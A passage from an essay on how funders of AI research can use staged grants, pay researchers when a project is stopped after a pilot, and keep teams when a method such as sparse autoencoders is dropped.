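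Automation also gives funders a reason to wait, as ARIA found. If AI systems will be able to do a piece of research next year for a fraction of the price, paying people to do it now mostly gets the result sooner. That may be worth the money if other work depends on the result. The second payment of any grant is a good time to check whether the work still needs funding.

### Keeping the researchers

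Staged funding moves risk from the funder to the researchers. In the example, the pilot leads to a stop 68% of the time. Few people with families and mortgages would take a job on those terms if they had an alternative, and many of them can get one at an AI company. If a funder saves money by cutting grants short, the best people may not apply, or applicants may propose milestones they already know they can meet.

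The funder can afford to share some of that risk. Suppose it promises to pay the team an extra sum if it stops X after the pilot, so that people can finish writing up their results and look for new work. If delay causes no loss, staged X remains better than Y as long as this payment is less than 3 units, which is more than the pilot cost. At 3 units, the expected payment would be 0.68 × 3 = 2.04, equal to X's whole advantage.

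Dropping the method but keeping the people is often better still. When Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, it moved to other interpretability problems. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the project that found so little advantage in sparse autoencoders, later helped lead Anthropic's work on translating a model's activity into words. A non-profit built around one agenda usually can't move people between projects as a large company can, so its funder could guarantee salaries for two years and use the reviews to decide on computing time, new hires and the choice of method.
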